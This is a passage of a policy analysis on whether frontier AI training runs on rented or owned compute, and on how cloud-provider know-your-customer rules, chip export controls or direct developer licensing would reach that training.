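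Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, both from companies that rent their compute. A list of the most capable models of 2025 would therefore probably show a higher rented share than a list of the largest runs.

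Most runs above 10^26 FLOP are probably missing from the count. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 such models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. If there were 10 by 2026, seven are missing besides the three known ones, and the rented share could be anything from 10% to 80%.

### By the largest sites

The remaining count uses data centres instead of models. Epoch AI gives the compute at the five largest sites as of late November 2026 and lists their users.

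| Site | Compute, H100e | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Abilene and New Carlisle serve only tenants and hold 38% of the compute at the five sites. Prometheus is entirely in-house and holds 16%. Owners and tenants share the other two sites, which hold 46%, so the rented share could be anywhere from 38% to 84%.

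The earlier estimate from SpaceX's prices narrows this range a little. It implies that tenants will use about 1.27 million H100e at the two Colossus sites once SpaceX has delivered everything it has promised. Colossus 1 supplies 276,000 of that, which leaves about a million at Colossus 2, or two-thirds of the site. The rented share of the five sites would then be between 58% and 74%, depending on how Microsoft and OpenAI divide Fairwater Atlanta.

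Sites under construction probably won't change this split much. According to Epoch AI, the five largest by planned power are Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Stargate New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion and Colossus 2. Again, two serve only tenants, one serves only its owner, and two are shared.

But Epoch AI cautions that a large data centre may never operate as one training cluster, even if its servers share a network. Developers can also link several campuses into one cluster, although this is still uncommon and nobody has demonstrated it at frontier scale. The ranking therefore shows who could do a very large run, and on whose machines.

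### What happens when a site changes category

Two disputes affect all four counts: whether a campus built for a single tenant should be classed as in-house, and how to treat Colossus 1, which SpaceX leased to Anthropic in May 2026.

For the first, the table below moves four sites into the in-house column. Epoch AI lists OpenAI or Anthropic as the only user of each. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had 470,000 H100e, Stargate Abilene had 250,000, Amazon's Mississippi site had 210,000, and Project Osmium, a Microsoft site that OpenAI uses, had 150,000. For the second, the table moves Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, as if the lease had always existed.

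| What is counted | Rented share | Single-tenant campuses as in-house | Colossus 1 as rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Their compute, end of 2025 | 48% | 30% | 52% |
| Known runs above 10^26 FLOP | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Known runs above 10^25 FLOP, owner known | 58% | 50–58% | 67% |
| Compute at the five largest sites, November 2026 | 38–84% | 0–46% | 38–84% |

Reclassifying the campuses lowers the rented share of compute by 18 percentage points. It also makes Anthropic a mostly in-house developer, since 57% of its compute was at New Carlisle and in Mississippi, while OpenAI remains a renter. The widest definition of dedicated capacity would bring every count to zero or close to it.

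The rented share of training runs hardly changes because the runs mostly came too early to use these sites. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Epoch AI first records working chips at New Carlisle and the Mississippi site in late June. These dates could be off by a few months, but Anthropic probably trained the model somewhere else. Project Osmium was already running by March 2025, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-4.1 or o3 there. That uncertainty explains the small range for runs above 10^25 FLOP.

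Colossus 1 has the opposite effect. Counting it as rented adds less than five points to the rented share of compute but raises the rented share of known runs above 10^26 FLOP from 33% to 100%. The second change would be a mistake, because xAI trained both Grok models there before Anthropic began using it. Runs should be classified by who used the machines at the time, and current capacity by who uses them now.

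### Against the aggregate share

The rented share of the world's AI compute was between 25% and 69% at the end of 2025, with a middle case of 45%. The rented share of frontier training, counted by compute, is 48%, which is very close to that middle case.

The match may be a coincidence. In the middle case, tenants rented about 7.2 million of the world's 16 million working H100e, and OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 2.9 million of that. Other tenants would have rented the remaining 4.3 million, which is 43% of the compute outside the five developers. The aggregate share is close to the five developers' 48% only because that 43% happens to be close to it too. If the aggregate share were 38%, the rest of the world would have rented about 32% of its compute, and if it were 62%, the rest of the world would have rented about 71%. Both are plausible, and nothing about the five developers' compute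 makes either less likely.

Weighted by FLOP, 14% of the training in known runs above 10^26 FLOP was on rented capacity, or none if the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is excluded. Even the lowest estimate of the rented share of all AI compute is well above 14%. The 45% estimate for all AI compute is therefore a poor guide to the largest known runs, because xAI did most or all of that training on its own machines.

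Including the missing runs could close or reverse the gap, since many of them are probably OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Any single percentage for frontier training should therefore come with its list of runs, its threshold and an owner for each run. Figures without these can't be checked and deserve no weight.

### Why the frontier share jumps

With three runs on the list, reclassifying one moves the share by 33 points. With 10 runs it would be 10 points, and with 30 it would be about three. Weighting by FLOP can make these changes larger, because one or two runs often account for most of the total.

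Chance alone could produce large swings in the share. Suppose each frontier run had an even chance of being on rented capacity, and each developer decided independently. In a year with three runs, the share would be 0% or 100% a quarter of the time. With 11 runs, that would almost never happen, but the share would still typically be about 15 points away from 50%.

Few models are near the frontier in any given year. Epoch AI counts the notable models each year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The historical median is three, and its central projection for 2030 is 11. The number of models above a fixed threshold such as 10^26 FLOP should grow much faster, to more than 200 by 2030. The rented share of models above that threshold would become steadier as their number grew, but by then most of them would be far from the frontier.

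The record for the largest data centre is similarly unstable. Between October 2025 and May 2026 it moved five times, from New Carlisle (rented) to Fairwater Atlanta (shared), back to New Carlisle, to Prometheus (in-house), to New Carlisle again and then back to Prometheus. A measure based only on the largest site would have changed category each time, although no developer had changed how it gets its compute.

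Developers don't choose between renting and owning separately for each run, either. A company usually trains successive models on the same kind of machines, so xAI's decision to build Colossus accounts for two of the three known runs above 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI bought the chips for a site of its own, several runs could move from rented to owned at once.

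## What licensing through cloud providers would reach

The share of frontier training runs on rented capacity can change sharply when one company builds its own cluster, so a law enforced through cloud companies would cover very different amounts of frontier training from year to year. Coverage also depends on which companies the law counts as providers. Researchers who proposed such laws wanted to count every company that supplies large amounts of compute, even to itself. American officials have since drafted much narrower rules for cloud companies, none of which would have required a provider to report a training run by OpenAI, Google or SpaceXAI.

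### Providers as a checkpoint

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers follow know-your-customer rules modelled on those for banks, which have to check who their customers are, keep records and act when they find illicit money. The checks would apply to customers whose compute use passes a threshold.

A year later Heim and colleagues, including Egan, expanded the idea into four roles for cloud providers. Providers act as securers by protecting developers' models and data from theft, and as record keepers by logging who used how much compute. They act as verifiers by confirming customers' identities and checking what kind of work those customers do, and as enforcers by restricting or cutting off customers that break the rules. Reporting to a government is a separate duty. Providers might hand over records only in response to a warrant or a violation, or the law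 might require them to report every very large run.

Licensing depends mostly on verification and enforcement, and cloud providers can verify only some of what a licence might require. They already meter usage for billing and monitor their hardware, which Heim and colleagues think is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from inference and measure its compute use. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers can't currently check which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. A provider could therefore confirm that a developer has a licence and that the run stays within the licensed size, but it could not check most of the safety conditions a regulator might attach.

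The scheme also covers developers that own their chips, because Heim and colleagues count companies that mainly supply themselves as providers. Meta's infrastructure division would therefore have to run the same checks on Meta's AI laboratory that CoreWeave would run on a tenant, and Meta couldn't avoid them by failing to list itself as a customer. In principle, the amount of training the law covers would then no longer depend on the share of frontier training that runs on rented capacity. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that close ties between provider and developer make oversight harder.

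### The American rules

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published a draft in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft would have covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. This included machines reserved for one customer.

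BIS's draft rule was aimed at foreigners. Cloud companies would have collected basic details from everyone who applied for an account, including name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. They would have had to verify the identity only of foreign customers and of foreign individuals who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later and said it might include a threshold for training compute.

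The draft defined a customer as someone who contracts with a provider for an account. A laboratory using its parent company's chips doesn't ordinarily do that, so the rule had no equivalent of Heim and colleagues' definition. The draft also didn't count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers. If ByteDance had rented from an American company's data centre in the United States, the company would have had to verify ByteDance's identity and report a large training run. Neither requirement might have applied if ByteDance had rented from the same company's Malaysian subsidiary.

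BIS expected about 900 companies to spend some 245,000 hours setting up their identity checks, and put the total cost of the rule between $270,672 and $171.7 million. During an earlier consultation, some commenters warned that hostile hackers would get around identity checks and that foreign customers might switch to clouds outside the United States. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the proposals to be ineffective.

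President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the training reports, though the identity checks also rested on an order from January 2021. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. The revocation also ended Order 14110's requirement that developers themselves report training above a compute threshold.

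### From customers to chips

Washington then focused on the narrower problem that Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. American export law covers the shipment of goods and technology. BIS had long advised that it didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the cloud company ships nothing to the user. Cloud companies had based their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

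In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. The rule didn't expressly address renting out the chips' computing power. Chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres built to sell compute to Chinese customers, and probably also to smuggling.

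Congress tried to settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to renting. When the Senate version appeared in December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

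BIS acted without the new law, releasing an interim rule on 15 November 2026 that was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the size of its number format.

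An H100 scores about 15,800 on that measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the 25% utilisation assumed earlier, 760 chips would take about 17 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. The cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 would be 2.7 times the limit. The rule therefore affects Chinese customers far below the frontier, and it applies based on how much capacity they can use rather than the size of any run.

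The rule also applies to more companies than the 2024 draft did. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it covers anyone who holds the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it, and American operators abroad get no exemption. An operator that starts using its chips to serve Chinese customers above the limit needs permission, because the change counts as a transfer. Operators already providing that much compute have 90 days to get a licence. BIS adds up capacity across data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites.

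Suppliers have to investigate their customers' customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its users, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule exempts data centres that provide compute only for commercial recommendation systems, so ByteDance could still rent machines abroad to recommend TikTok videos. The exemption would no longer apply if ByteDance also trained a language model on those machines.

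It isn't clear that BIS has the power to do all this, and a court might eventually have to decide. The law firm WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. Yet as late as July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described concern in Washington that China could "lawfully access" advanced chips through the cloud. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable.

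Congress may settle it first. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not passed when Eastland wrote. One, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Eastland reports that the act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a permanent ban in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

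These export controls govern whether companies from certain countries may use American chips. A regulator could not use them to find out what OpenAI or Anthropic is training. A licensing requirement for dangerous training would have to apply to everyone, including American developers using American clouds.

### A licence that only landlords enforce

Suppose many countries, including the United States and China, agreed that no one may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without a licence. Suppose also that only companies that rent out compute had to enforce this rule. These companies would ask large tenants to show a licence, measure their use and stop unlicensed runs.

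A provider would have to ask early about a tenant's training run, because the total FLOP is known only when the run ends. A reasonable threshold for asking is about 13,000 H100e, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year at 25% utilisation. The provider would not need to ask anyone renting a few hundred chips. Providers would also have to share records, since a developer could train half a model on one cloud and finish it on another.

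| Developer | Who would ask for the licence | Where nobody would ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and its other clouds | On chips it might buy for Ohio, from 2028 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, SpaceX | Possibly on its leased TPUs |
| SpaceXAI | Any cloud it still rents from | At the Colossus sites |
| Google DeepMind | SpaceX, for the GPUs Google rents there | On Google's own TPUs |
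| Meta | CoreWeave, Google and Nebius, for rented capacity | At Prometheus and its other sites |
| DeepSeek | Nobody, if it trains on its own chips | At its own clusters |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Owners of foreign data centres, if the press reports are right | On their own chips |

OpenAI could not easily avoid such a licence today. If Oracle refused to host an unlicensed run at Abilene, Microsoft and CoreWeave would also be required to refuse it. OpenAI could avoid the licence in Ohio if it buys its own chips, because SB Energy would then be renting out only a building and would not have to ask what happens inside.

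Most of the companies that rent computing capacity to Anthropic could check its licence, though some, like Amazon, have a lot to lose by refusing to serve it. The TPUs financed with Broadcom's help would be harder to cover, because the company that leases them out doesn't monitor the machines and the company that runs the data centre doesn't rent out the chips.

SpaceX would have to ask Anthropic and Google for licences, but not its own laboratory, SpaceXAI. If a company owned by investors holds the chips at Colossus 2, as press reports suggested it might, SpaceXAI would also formally be renting them. The law would cover that part of Colossus 2, along with Anthropic's TPUs, only if it counted financing companies as providers.

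Google and Meta could avoid licensing checks by training on their own chips, without buying more hardware. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 17 days on the roughly 280,000 H100e that Google rents from SpaceX, and SpaceX would have to ask for a licence. Google could instead train on its TPUs and use the rented GPUs for something else. Meta could train at Prometheus and run its recommendation systems on rented chips.

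To train without renting, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to buy chips, but relatively few. Completing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 52,000 H100e. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, a site with that capacity in Nvidia GB200s would cost about $1.3 billion, and one able to complete a Grok 4-sized run in the same time would cost about $6.5 billion. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term commitments. A developer would have no reason to build such a site unless it had been refused a licence, so the current rented share could overstate how much training a licence would control.

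For Chinese developers, the effect of licensing through cloud providers would depend on where they train. DeepSeek would not be renting in Inner Mongolia, so no cloud provider would check it for a licence there. An outside developer training at Horinger would have to show a licence to Huawei, and ByteDance would have to show one to Oracle. Many of these companies' training runs, such as the one for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, may also be too small to need a licence.

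American policy may also be reducing the number of Chinese training runs that a foreign cloud provider could check. If the November rule works, data centres in South-East Asia will stop renting large clusters to Chinese developers, who will train on whatever chips they have in China. The Commerce Department had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 sales to China. If Alibaba's 75,000 chips were as fast as H200s, it could use them to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months without renting any capacity.

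Of the three known runs above 10^26 FLOP, only the one for Claude Opus 4 would have involved a landlord asking for a licence.

### Making companies check themselves

The obvious fix is to adopt the definition Heim and colleagues proposed and make companies responsible for compute they supply to themselves. Owning and renting would then carry the same duties, so a developer refused a licence would gain nothing by buying chips. Regulators wouldn't need to decide whether New Carlisle counts as a private cluster or whether the financing company behind Colossus 2 counts as renting out compute. Companies should also have the records this requires. Google regularly reviews how it allocates TPUs between teams, and Meta measures how many GPU-hours pass between faults in its training runs, so both already track internal use closely.

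The weakness is that the check no longer involves anyone outside the company. Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies to airlines, which verify passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding. This works because the airline and the passenger are separate. At SpaceXAI, the staff who would have to refuse an unlicensed run work for the same chief executive as the staff who want to start it. Heim and colleagues start from the worry that governments rely on AI companies' own reports and that companies have growing reasons to obscure the facts. Extending the duties in-house brings that problem back for about half of the leading developers' compute.

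Requiring a company to keep detailed internal records would still do some good. To hide a run, the company would have to falsify them. That would be another offence, and more employees would know about it. Inspectors could compare the records with electricity bills. But it is hard to believe that an infrastructure team would cut off its own company's flagship model, so someone else would have to enforce the rules.

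### Attaching duties to the chips

Another approach is to attach the duties to the hardware, so that they apply to whoever holds it. The November rule already works roughly this way abroad. It treats an operator's change of customers as a transfer of the chips, and earlier rules stop Chinese companies from buying the same chips. Whether a Chinese developer owns, leases or rents the machines therefore matters much less than it would under a rule for cloud companies. This approach would also cover Anthropic's leased TPUs and any chips OpenAI buys for Ohio, which a licence enforced by companies that rent out compute might miss.

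Technology may make this easier to enforce. The Chip Security Act, also attached to the defence bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But Eastland reports that, days before the bill was due, Nvidia announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show government auditors where its processors are. According to ABP Live, Nvidia had also indicated that it would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

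Location tracking doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. It would detect a server moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but not an unlicensed model being trained on 50,000 GPUs in Ohio. Enforcing a FLOP limit through hardware would mean recording how much work each chip does and combining the results across tens of thousands of chips, which is much more intrusive. American export rules apply to chips sent abroad, so covering an American company training at home would require a separate law. Huawei's chips would be covered only if China took part, and smuggled chips might not be covered at all.

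Heim and colleagues prefer cloud controls to controls on physical chips partly because cloud controls are more flexible. A provider can cut off one customer or one kind of work, whereas an export licence must be decided before the chips ship, when nobody knows every job they will run.

### Licensing the developers by name

A government could also license developers directly, no matter who owns the chips they train on. Google would then need a licence to train Gemini whether it used rented GPUs or its own TPUs. The licence could also cover things that a cloud company can't check, such as safety tests or the developer's internal use of powerful models before release.

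Congress is already considering a law of this kind, though it would not require a licence. Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to Politico reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Direct licensing is practical because there are only about nine frontier developers, including the main Chinese ones. With so few companies, the share of frontier training runs on rented capacity is unstable, but a regulator doesn't need that figure because it can ask each company where it trains, who owns the machines and what it plans to run next. BIS's 2024 draft rule would have made about 900 cloud companies set up identity checks, but the government would have learned nothing from them about American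 developers' training runs.

The number of sites is also manageable. A site needs about 52,000 H100e to complete 10^26 FLOP within 90 days, and about 16 million H100e were working worldwide at the end of 2025. There could have been at most about 300 such sites, even if every chip had been in a cluster of exactly that size. The real number was much smaller, because many chips were in smaller data centres and the biggest sites held several times the minimum. Sites this large need so much power and cooling that outsiders can find them in satellite images and building permits. Inspectors could visit all of them, but could not realistically visit every cloud customer.

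This advantage may not last if the threshold stays fixed. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, while the number near the frontier stays around 11. A regulator could raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, but then a model that would have needed a licence in 2026 might not need one in 2030, despite being just as capable. Direct licensing also has to work country by country. The US government can't license DeepSeek, and a Chinese licence would reassure other governments only if they could check how China enforced it.

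A more immediate weakness is that a regulator can only license developers it knows about. Cloud checks, which Heim and colleagues present as an addition to rules for developers rather than a replacement, help because a customer's spending grows before the company becomes well known. New companies usually rent before they can afford to build, as xAI did when it trained Grok 2 on Oracle's chips a year before Grok 3. A rule that made Oracle report its largest customers would have put xAI on a regulator's list before Colossus opened. Cloud companies would not have noticed DeepSeek, though, because its parent hedge fund already had thousands of chips.
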